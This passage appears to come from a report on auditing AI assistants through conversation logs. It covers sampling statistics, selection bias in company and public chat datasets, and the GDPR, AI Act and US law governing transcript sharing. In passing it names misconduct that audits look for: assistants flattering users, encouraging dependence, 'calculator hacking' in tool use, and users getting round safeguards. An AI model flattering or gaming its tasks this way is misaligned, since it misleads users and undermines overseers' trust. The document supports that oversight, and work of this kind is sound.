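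Risk-targeted sampling draws more heavily from conversations that are likely to contain problems. Suppose that a million conversations contain 100 cases of some conduct and that the auditor can have only 10,000 read closely. A random 10,000 would contain one case on average. But suppose a quick screen for warning signs picks out 10,000 conversations that contain 90 of the cases, leaving 10 among the other 990,000. The auditor samples 5,000 from each group and finds about 45 cases in the risky group and probably none in the other. Because the auditor sampled half of the risky group, each case found there represents two, and the estimated total is about 90.

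The difficulty comes from the low-risk group, where the auditor reads only one in 198 conversations. The auditor will usually find nothing there, which makes the estimate slightly too low. About one time in twenty, a case turns up, counts as 198 cases, and pushes the estimate to 288. These errors average out only over many audits. Skewed sampling works best for collecting examples of a known failure, and for conduct so rare that a random sample would show nothing. Williams and colleagues suggest it, with a correction afterwards, for catastrophic failures that happen once in ten million conversations.

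### How many conversations are enough

If a fraction p of conversations contain some conduct, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this probability must be 0.05, so n must be about 3/p, or 30,000 conversations for conduct that occurs in 1 in 10,000. Conversely, an auditor who finds no cases in a random sample of 30,000 can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, as long as the judge would have recognised a case.

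Estimating a rate takes many more conversations than finding a single case. A sample of 30,000 conversations would contain three cases on average, but it could easily contain one or five. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the auditor needs about 96 cases, or about 960,000 conversations.

Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard when they looked for new kinds of misconduct in GPT-5.4's traffic. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled items, they could rule out new kinds of misconduct at rates above roughly 1 in 35,000. The 3/p rule would have given 1 in 233,000, but it holds only if an auditor recognises a new kind the first time it appears.

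Both calculations treat the conversations as independent, but conversations from the same person are not. Someone who asks the assistant every night whether the neighbours are spying on them will produce thirty similar conversations in a month. Hicke and Tomlinson found that habits differed a lot between users but that each user's habits changed very little over time.

Suppose the 30,000 conversations come from 3,000 people, ten each, and the conduct affects 1 user in 10,000, but in all of that user's conversations. The sample is then worth only 3,000 conversations from different people, and the chance of seeing a case falls from 95% to 26%. Usually, a user's conversations are only partly correlated. With m conversations per user and a correlation of ρ between them, a sample of n conversations is worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten per user and a correlation of 0.2,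 the 30,000 are worth about 10,700.

An auditor can avoid the problem by taking one conversation per user, but heavy users then count no more than people who tried the assistant once, and conduct such as encouraging dependence may well be concentrated among heavy users. The auditor can instead keep all the conversations and widen the error bars. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from about 235,000 people, and bases its confidence intervals on the number of accounts.

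### What drops out before the sampling starts

In OpenAI's replay study, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats and traffic from OpenAI employees, Enterprise customers, the API and the coding tool Codex. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with an attached file, such as a contract or a blood test result. They note that their rates best represent the traffic that remained.

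A filter causes selection bias when the conversations that pass it differ from the rest in ways connected with the conduct being audited. Excluding deleted and temporary chats may well cause this bias, because people often have a reason for not wanting a record, and that reason may also be what makes the conversation risky. An auditor working continuously could in principle sample deleted chats before OpenAI erases them, if the law allows it.

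Business use is a larger gap. OpenAI does not by default train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A study limited to data cleared for training therefore misses most business use of the models, including their use inside other companies' products. An assistant on a bank's website, following the bank's system prompt, could behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

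Some of the records missing from the sample still exist, and the company could sample them if its contracts allowed. Others were not kept because the customers have zero-retention agreements. An auditor should list the two kinds separately, because later work can include only the first.

A filter can also remove the people a rule is meant to protect. OpenAI's large 2025 study of ChatGPT use excluded minors, economist David Deming, one of its researchers, told Harvard (2025). That precaution is sensible in a study of general use, but it would leave teenagers out of any audit that used the same data to check the Model Spec's rules for them.

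The dates of the conversations also affect what an audit finds. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Their questions about schoolwork climbed in late August, fell by half over the winter break and faded again in summer. A company that supplied only conversations from July would make almost any problem with homework look smaller. Misconduct rates can change even when the model doesn't. In OpenAI's data, the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

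The safest arrangement is for the auditor to draw the dates at random from the whole period under review. Publishing them only after the study, as Anthropic does with its sampling windows, makes it harder for anyone to plant conversations in the sample.

### Logs that developers volunteer

OpenAI gets some API traffic by offering developers free usage in return. In December 2024 it began giving developers who shared their prompts and the models' replies up to 11 million free tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The offer was due to end the following February, but OpenAI extended it and still runs a version. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organisations in the higher usage tiers get 1 million tokens a day on one group of models, mostly the larger ones, and 10 million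 on a group of smaller models. Those in the lowest two tiers get a quarter of each amount. Enterprise customers and accounts with zero data retention can't share traffic in this way.

These terms are likely to attract an unusual set of developers. Eleven million free tokens a day could cover a student's project, but only about 1% of the needs of a company that uses a billion a day. An organisation can also choose which projects to share, so it might share a prototype and keep its live product private. OpenAI asks developers not to include sensitive or confidential information. The free allowance also doesn't cover tool use, where failures such as calculator hacking occur.

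Developers volunteer the logs, but their users may have had little say in the decision. OpenAI requires developers to confirm that they have the necessary permissions.

Volunteered logs are useful for discovering problems, since a breach found in one is still a real breach, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often API customers encounter those problems.

### The Claude samples of 2026

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of conversations with Claude and Anthropic ran them. Groups at Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. Each study used its own random sample from a fixed window in April and May 2026.

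All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, which are for individual consumers. Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and included Claude Code users only if they had opted in to letting it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic reports the Stanford finding that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of "Claude conversations", but the finding covers only consumers' chats on one website. We can't tell from this sample whether businesses delegate more consequential work or less.

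The METR sample has a more serious gap because it leaves out business plans, where much professional programming presumably happens. METR wants to know how much time newer models save, and Anthropic chose a window that included a model release so that it could compare conversations before and after. This helps, since the same kinds of users are missing from both periods. But the mix of users may change. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's traffic shifted towards more complex tasks over six months mainly because new users arrived with different habits, while existing users hardly changed. Similarly, a new model could look faster because it attracts more experienced programmers.

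Anthropic also removed some results after the sampling. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* reports that the company removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they broke its usage policies. Anthropic, however, says it shared most of the clusters describing misuse and withheld only those that described how users had got round its safeguards. By its count, the clusters it altered or removed covered 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's.

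Leaving out 4% of conversations hardly matters for a study of how people divide work with an assistant, but those conversations may contain most of the evidence for an audit of how well Claude resists attempts to get around its safeguards.

### Public and donated collections

Anyone can read and study public collections of conversations without a company's permission. The conversations in these collections were also filtered, though in different ways.

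WildChat, the best known, comes from two free chatbots that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI hosted on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and datasets, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The first release contained 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson compared that version with Bing Copilot's private traffic. These were the shares of some topics among people who had used each service on no more than ten days:

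| Topic | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's most active ones. From about September 2024, much of WildChat also consisted of prompts built on identical templates, for tasks such as translation, rather than real conversations. There were thousands of these prompts, so Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything after that date from their main analysis.

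Some of the difference must come from the products, because people use a search engine's assistant for different things than a free copy of ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It compares Australian conversations from WildChat with OpenAI's own usage figures, and warns that the two may differ in their users, dates and classification methods. The cleanest test is still by Williams and colleagues, who compared WildChat with OpenAI's traffic. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to depend on for any one category.

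WildChat shows some things that companies leave out. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that two AI companies' recent usage reports never mention erotic content, which is plentiful in WildChat. Researchers then apply their own filters. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat's first release, dropped those that ended in an immediate refusal or were marked as explicit, adversarial or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. These filters make sense for a study of failures that users don't notice, but they would remove the conversations an auditor needs to study unnecessary refusals.

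LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large as WildChat's first release and covers more models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that it holds a million conversations with 25 models, from up to 210,000 IP addresses. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from a public demonstration site where visitors picked a model from a list, so many visitors were probably trying the models out. *RAW* (2026), a study of how chatbots' refusals affect users, notes that the release has no timestamps or user identifiers. Auditors using the release therefore can't tell whether fifty similar conversations came from fifty people or from one, so they can't correct for repeated users.

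Other collections contain conversations that users made public themselves. ShareGPT was an early one, and *ShareChat* (2025) gathers shared links from five services. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counted 129,584 conversations in one version of ShareChat, including 94,086 from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. By the 3/p rule, 911 conversations are enough to find conduct that occurs about once in 300, but most conduct that worries auditors is far rarer.

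People share conversations because they were useful, funny or alarming, so shared links provide little evidence about dull ones. Some collections include only some of these links. *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, studied 100,342 conversations from links that search engines had indexed and web archives had preserved. Many users had little idea this could happen, and about 8% of the conversations contained private details.

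Conversations with companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, are even harder to sample. *AICompanionBench* (2026) collected 43,851 snippets of conversation with the chatbot Replika from screenshots that 7,074 people had posted on Reddit. The screenshots show moments that people chose to post, usually without the earlier conversation that led to them.

Chu and colleagues began with 553 whole transcripts donated by users of Replika and of Character.AI, where users create the characters they talk to. They removed transcripts that were too short and those in which the roleplay had nothing to do with the user's real identity, which left 145. They kept 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts (82%) but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI (20%). The filter suited a study of vulnerable people, but the remaining transcripts can't represent ordinary use of Character.AI, which people visit largely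 for roleplay. The 47 Replika transcripts averaged 564 turns, but the median was 30, so a few very long ones supplied most of the text. Chu and colleagues therefore based their conversation-level analyses on the 47 dialogues rather than the 26,492 turns.

Pooling collections adds conversations but doesn't remove a bias that the collections share. The AI Observatory, which Guo describes in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, combines 24,521 conversations from seven datasets, all collected with users' consent, as an independent check on companies' reports. It covers 52 models, with an average of about 470 conversations per model. That is enough to notice if a company's account of common uses is badly wrong, but too few to find conduct that occurs in less than about 0.6% of one model's conversations.

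### Reweighting a sample

If the auditor knows how a sample differs from the full traffic, they can correct part of the difference by reweighting. They give each group of conversations more or less weight so that its share of the weighted sample matches its share of the traffic.

Suppose that an assistant flatters users in 2% of creative-writing conversations and 0.5% of all others. In a sample with WildChat's 21.6% share of creative writing, the overall rate would be 0.82%. To match the topic mix of Copilot's occasional users, the auditor would weight each creative-writing conversation by 0.16 and every other conversation by 1.23. The rate would then fall to 0.55%, which is correct for that mix.

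This only works if the conversations within a group are alike. If WildChat's users write erotica and Copilot's write birthday poems, creative writing is too broad a group, and the 0.55% is wrong. The auditor can use narrower groups, but then needs each one's share of the full traffic, which usually only the company can supply. Weighting also can't make up for a group that is missing from the sample, such as teenagers in a sample of adults.

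Large weights also waste much of the sample. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are from small businesses, but small businesses account for 30% of all traffic. Each of those 100 has to count as 30 conversations, while each of the others counts as about 0.7. The usual formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each conversation, gives about 1,050. The auditor has paid to have 10,000 conversations judged but can estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as with 1,050 drawn at random. If one of the small businesses is unusual, its conversations will noticeably affect the estimate.

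### Putting limits on the part nobody saw

When reweighting can't be justified, the auditor can still work out how high or low the overall rate could be:

overall rate = covered share × observed rate + (1 − covered share) × unseen rate

Suppose the logs cover 40% of traffic and 0.5% of the covered conversations show the conduct. The overall rate is 0.2% (0.5% of 40%) if the conduct never occurs in the unseen 60%, and 60.2% if it occurs in every unseen conversation. Without assumptions about the unseen conversations, the rate could be anywhere between these two figures, leaving aside sampling and classifier error. A larger sample of the covered conversations would not narrow this range.

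The lower limit is useful even though the upper one looks uninformative. If the company had promised that the conduct occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, the audit has shown that this is false, whatever the missing conversations contain.

To get a lower ceiling, the auditor has to assume a limit on how much higher the rate is in the unseen conversations than in the covered ones. If it is at most five times as high, the unseen rate is at most 2.5% and the overall rate is at most 1.7%. If it is at most ten times as high, the overall ceiling is 3.2%. Because the result depends heavily on this factor, an auditor should publish the ceiling for several values and give a reason for preferring one. Differences between groups of covered conversations give some idea of which values are plausible. For example, the potential for disempowerment was at least eight times as common in Claude conversations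 about relationships as in those about software. Assuming a factor of five would be risky if the unseen conversations might be largely about the worst topics.

A small sample of the missing part is more useful than any of these assumptions. Suppose the company agrees to run the same facet on 3,000 random conversations from the unseen 60%, and 15 of them show the conduct. The rate is again 0.5%, with a 95% range of about 0.3% to 0.8%. The overall rate then lies between roughly 0.4% and 0.7%, a range that another million conversations from the covered part could not have established.

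That remedy works only for conversations that still exist. Suppose a quarter of the unseen part, or 15% of all traffic, came from deleted chats and zero-retention customers, and the company could sample only the other three quarters. If those again showed a rate of 0.5%, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 15.4%.

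## Meeting data-protection law

Suppose an outside auditor asks an AI company for 10,000 transcripts from users in the European Union, to check whether its assistant flatters people. Both sides have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which the UK has kept in a similar form. The GDPR has no special rule for audits of AI assistants, so its general rules apply. How they apply depends heavily on whether the auditor needs the raw text, a redacted version or only counts for groups of conversations.

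### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Raw logs qualify because the company can tie each conversation to an account and because users write their names, employers and illnesses into their messages. If the company replaces account names with codes and keeps the key, the logs become pseudonymised data, which can be tied to a person only with additional information, in this case the key. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, in which nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used.

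For years it was unclear whether the same file could be personal data for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. The EU's highest court addressed this question in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed pseudonymised versions of some comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments.

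The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected and passed to Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The court held that the comments related to their writers because opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to whoever holds them. The same reasoning should apply to chats, so a user's message about immigration is also information about the user. But the court also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient. If Deloitte had no way of identifying the writers, the comments might not have been personal data in its hands. The SRB still had to tell the writers who would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and knew who had written them.

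### Three tests for anonymity

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued draft guidance reflecting the ruling in July 2026. It took comments until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the text may still change. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* explains that guidance from 2014 had considered whether the company "or any other person" could identify someone, and had stressed destroying the raw identifiers. Under that earlier guidance, a company that kept its chats could hardly call anything drawn from them anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another.

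The draft has three criteria:

- **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one person. On a busy street there may be several people in black suits and several with dogs, but only one in a black suit with a dog. A long transcript will almost always fail, since no two people write the same forty messages.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. A chat fails if the user pasted in a cover letter that is also on their website.
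- **No inference.** The data support no specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on their own data, rather than on general knowledge.

An auditor can check the last criterion by producing the results twice, with and without one person's records. If a reader could draw the same conclusion about that person both times, the conclusion came from the population at large. Differential privacy turns a similar comparison into a mathematical guarantee.

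Group figures can also reveal information about one person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that a team of five of them costs €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. An audit that published one table by country and another by topic could allow the same kind of subtraction.

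Data that pass all three criteria are safe to treat as anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but that depends on a closer assessment of whether someone could single out a real person. The chance of identification only has to be insignificant in practice, not zero.

The EDPB is strict about when the risk of re-identification counts as insignificant. Depending on who could get hold of the data, the people who might try to re-identify users can include rogue employees, relatives, investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. A contract forbidding re-identification helps, but less than a legal ban. The EDPB cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try, and it expects AI agents to make attempts easier. The company's security also matters, because a hacker who steals both the redacted transcripts and the originals can match them. If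 redaction fails for ten of the 10,000 people, the whole file counts as personal data unless the auditor can handle those ten separately.

### The motivated intruder

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office uses a test that is easier to carry out, based on whether a motivated intruder could identify someone from the data. The intruder is a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge who uses publicly available resources, such as the internet, libraries and public records. The intruder may also question people who know the target, but has no specialist hacking skills and doesn't commit burglary. The test assumes a motive, so the company can't argue that nobody would be interested. An auditor can run it by giving a few capable people a fixed time to try to identify people in the data.

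In its basic form, the test may not account for people who already know the user. For example, the user's sister would immediately recognise a chat about a quarrel over a grandmother's house, even though a stranger might not be able to tell whose it was.

Anthropic combined the British and European approaches for its 2026 pilot. It assessed the group results against the EDPB's three criteria and assumed an intruder who had the most capable AI models and full knowledge of the method. Under its threat model, the intruder can succeed by narrowing a result to a small set of real people, and how small the set must be depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster to twenty people is less worrying if it is about swimming than if it is about ending a relationship. The outside testers who played the intruder did not identify anyone.

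Anthropic doesn't try to make the results anonymous every time it uses Clio. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, results from safety-focused runs can be linked to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff can see them. Those results are therefore personal data, at least for Anthropic.

### Controllers and processors

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data for the controller, under its instructions. The AI company is normally the controller of consumers' chats. For a business workspace or API traffic, the business customer is usually the controller and the AI company its processor, so the company can't open those logs for its own audit unless the customer allows it. This helps explain why audit samples so often leave out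 business logs.

An outside auditor could also be a processor. The contract is fairly standard, and the company's legal basis covers the work. But a processor follows the controller's instructions, which is awkward when the controller is the company being audited. An auditor that decides independently what to look for is itself a controller, so it needs its own legal basis and carries its own liability.

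The auditor's role also affects whether the data are anonymous. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf, the EDPB treats the records as personal data for the agency too, because the retailer can identify the customers. If a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute itself can identify the patients. The same redacted transcripts could therefore be personal data for a consultant working on the company's instructions but anonymous for a university.

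An auditor may have duties even if it never receives a transcript. The Court of Justice has held that a party that helps determine the purposes and means of processing can be a joint controller, sharing responsibility for that processing, without having access to the data. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot could plausibly be joint controllers because they designed their own studies, so the agreement for such an audit should settle in advance who answers users' complaints.

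### Finding a legal basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Reading a transcript counts as a use, and so does redacting one, because the data is still personal when redaction begins.

Consent has to be informed, specific and freely given, and people can withdraw it. It works well for donated chats but badly for a prevalence study, where including only people who consent causes selection bias.

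The legal-obligation basis applies only if EU or national law requires the company to process the data. A regulator's binding order could qualify, but the company's contract with an auditor could not. A university or public body may be able to use a separate basis for tasks in the public interest, if the law gives it such a task.

Most private audits will therefore depend on legitimate interests, which involve a three-part test:

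1. The company or the auditor must be pursuing a legitimate interest. Checking whether a widely used assistant follows its maker's published rules should pass easily.
2. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would do the job reasonably well.
3. The users' interests and rights must not override the interest in the audit. What users would reasonably expect matters here, and so do safeguards such as redaction and short retention.

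Necessity is the hardest requirement for the request for 10,000 raw transcripts to meet. The company could have a model answer the flattery facet for every conversation and report the counts. The auditor would still want to read some conversations to check how often the model was right. If the model is right 90% of the time, reading a random 300 would measure its accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points. Reading all 10,000 would narrow that to 0.6 points, but would expose 33 times as many private conversations to the auditor. An ordinary audit of flattery probably doesn't need the extra precision.

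For the third part, the EDPB says that anonymising data immediately and deleting the originals counts in the controller's favour. The company can't take full advantage of this in an audit, because someone may need the originals later to check that the logs were genuine. Users also have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company has to stop unless it can show compelling grounds.

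### Using old chats for a new purpose

The company collected the chats to run an assistant, and the GDPR forbids reusing them for an incompatible purpose. Article 6(4) lists the factors for judging compatibility: the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which the company collected the data, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. The link favours an audit, since checking a service is close to providing it, but the sensitivity of the chats counts against one.

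The GDPR makes it easier to reuse personal data for scientific research. It treats research as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for if the researchers meet the safeguards in Article 89, chiefly using no more data than they need and pseudonymising or anonymising it where the research allows. Article 89 also lets EU or national law limit people's rights of access, correction and objection where those rights would seriously impair the research. Researchers can keep data longer than others can. But Article 89 is not itself a legal basis for processing data, and it doesn't oblige a company to give anyone data.

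An audit may not count as scientific research. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on research in April 2026 and took comments until June 25, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. A university study with a published method and the freedom to publish its findings has a good claim to being research, but the claim is weak for a private check whose results go only to the company's lawyers.

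### Health, religion and people who never used the assistant

Article 9, the hardest part of the GDPR for anyone who wants to read chats, prohibits processing special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of its own exemptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of those exemptions, so an auditor can pass the three-part test for legitimate interests and still have no right to read a chat about depression.

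Leaving out sensitive conversations wouldn't work well, because people mention their health in the middle of questions about work or travel. When a dataset mixes special-category data with other data and nobody can separate them, the Court of Justice applies the stricter rules to the whole dataset.

Two exemptions might cover an audit. The first, explicit consent, fails when users write about someone else. If a woman asks how to cope with her husband's drinking, the transcript contains health data about him, and she can't consent on his behalf. The GDPR doesn't apply to her own use of the chatbot, because that is a private, household matter, but it still applies to the company and the auditor.

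The second is for research, and it needs a basis in EU or national law. National laws differ, so an auditor studying users in several countries may need to check each country's rules. Germany's law, for example, allows research without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people whose data is used.

Even a company that releases only counts has to process sensitive text first, such as health details. The European Data Protection Board presumes that anonymisation shares the legal basis and exemption of the earlier processing if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. That helps only if the company already had an exemption for holding the health details, which is debatable for a general-purpose chatbot that never asked for explicit consent.

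### What users must be told

The company has to tell users why it processes their chats, on what legal basis, and who will receive the chats, at least by category. It has to tell them about any new purpose before it starts processing chats for it. Under EDPS v SRB, the company must give users this information even if the auditor will be unable to identify anyone.

It isn't always clear where companies tell users that people may read their conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. When 404 Media asked where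 OpenAI had told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the investigation was published. A help page may not be enough notice if users have no reason to look for it.

Anthropic tells users on its Clio page that it may share group-level findings with outsiders or the public. It also discloses that some results can be traced back to accounts, which is useful because the EDPB wants companies to avoid words such as "anonymous" and "de-identified" while people are still identifiable.

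The husband in the earlier example also has a right to know, because the GDPR covers people whose data came from someone else. The company usually has no way to contact him. It can rely on an exception when informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect their interests in other ways, such as publishing a notice.

### Impact assessments and transfers abroad

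A controller has to write a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the safeguards. Large-scale use of special-category data always requires one. The GDPR gives no number for "large scale", but regulators' guidance lists nine warning signs of high risk, and any two are usually enough to require an assessment. An audit that involves reading chats has at least two of these signs, sensitive data and vulnerable people, so it should have an assessment. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the controller has to consult the regulator before the processing begins.

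In Anthropic's pilot, its legal and privacy teams reviewed every final study design against the standards the company applies to its own research. The EDPB asks companies to record how they anonymised the data and how they tested the anonymisation, and to keep that record.

Personal data can be sent outside the European Economic Area only if the EU has decided that the destination protects it adequately or a substitute is in place, most often standard contract clauses together with an assessment of local surveillance law. Viewing transcripts stored in Dublin from California counts as a transfer. The adequacy decision for the United States covers only organisations certified under the Data Privacy Framework, which many non-profits can't join. An American non-profit auditor that can't join would need the contract clauses.

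The law is less clear when redacted transcripts are personal data for the company but anonymous for a recipient in the US. A cautious company would treat sending them as a transfer of personal data. Anonymous group counts can be sent to any country.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), the Commission wanted to add a "relative" definition of personal data, under which information would be personal only for a holder able to identify the person. This would have made redacted transcripts easier to share. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

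Member states dropped the new definition from their first compromise text, along with a proposed definition of scientific research, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. They agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU (2026) included a paragraph on what happens when someone passes on pseudonymised data, which an auditor would need to know.

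The member states' position also includes an article on using personal data for AI. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb reads this article as a presumption that any processing "in the context of AI" serves a legitimate interest. If read that broadly, the article would also help an auditor with Article 6, though the auditor would still need an exemption under Article 9. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EDPS consider a special provision for developing and deploying AI unnecessary because legitimate interests can already cover it. They welcome the Commission's plan for common impact-assessment templates.

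None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on its position before it can negotiate with the member states. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament has paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the European People's Party. For now, an auditor has to work with the current GDPR, the SRB ruling and the EDPB's draft.

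### Whether anyone has a right to the logs

The GDPR can allow a company to share logs with an auditor but doesn't require it to. The EU's AI Act can require companies to give access, though mainly to regulators.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to check that the maker complies with the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has is insufficient or it suspects a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Neither article mentions conversations with users, but "further information" could plausibly cover a sample of them. An order to hand over that sample would place the company under a legal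 obligation, which a private auditor can't do. But the request would have to concern a duty under the Act, and a company's promise not to flatter users isn't necessarily one.

The AI Act's explicit rules on logs apply to high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, but usually not to general chatbots. Once these rules take effect, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, show them to the authorities on request and monitor how their systems perform in use. The required logs record events and may not include the full text of conversations.

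Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to gather evidence about serious risks in real use after release. Privacy-preserving logging is one of several methods they can choose, along with user feedback and incident reports. They also agree to give independent evaluators access to their models for this purpose. This access lets evaluators send test prompts, but not read what users wrote.

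The Digital Services Act comes closest to giving outsiders a right to data. It lets researchers approved by a national regulator obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. It applies to an AI assistant only if the European Commission has designated the service as one of these, and the researchers must still comply with the GDPR.

Users have the strongest right to conversation data, since the GDPR lets them request a copy of their own, which they can then give to an auditor. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. Audits of donated chats have the same selection problems as any volunteered data, but they don't depend on the company's willingness to cooperate. The Digital Omnibus could weaken this right, because the Commission's original proposal would let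 companies refuse access requests they consider abusive, including some made for purposes other than data protection.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, so an audit has to be consistent with what the company told its users. Many states also have their own privacy laws. California's excludes de-identified data if the company publicly commits not to re-identify anyone and contractually requires recipients to follow the same rule. California's law therefore gives contracts considerably more weight than the EDPB does.

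The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer communication or data-processing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' stored communications, with exceptions such as the consent of the sender or recipient. Congress wrote it with email and rented computers in mind, and it is unclear how well it fits a chatbot. If the AI company is the intended recipient of a user's message, it may be able to consent to the disclosure. A separate rule protects material that a company holds only to store or process for a customer and is not allowed to look at for other purposes. A business customer's API traffic could therefore have more protection than a consumer's chats.

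The safest course for an American audit is to get users' consent or to disclose no conversation contents, for example by reporting only group counts. Metadata are also easier to share than contents, because the Act generally lets a company give non-content records to anyone except the government.

No federal law gives private auditors a right to see chat logs. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions, as it did with makers of companion chatbots in 2025. A court can order a company to produce logs in a lawsuit, as one did with OpenAI.

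### The 10,000 transcripts in three forms

The auditor's request looks quite different depending on what the company hands over. This comparison assumes an independent auditor.

| | Raw text | Redacted text | Group counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data for the auditor? | Yes | Usually; long free text is hard to anonymise | No, if the counts pass the three criteria |
| Auditor's role | Controller | Controller, unless the text is anonymous for the auditor | None for reading the counts; possibly joint controller if it designed the analysis |
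| Legitimate interests | Weak on necessity | Stronger, especially for a small sample | Needed for the analysis behind the counts |
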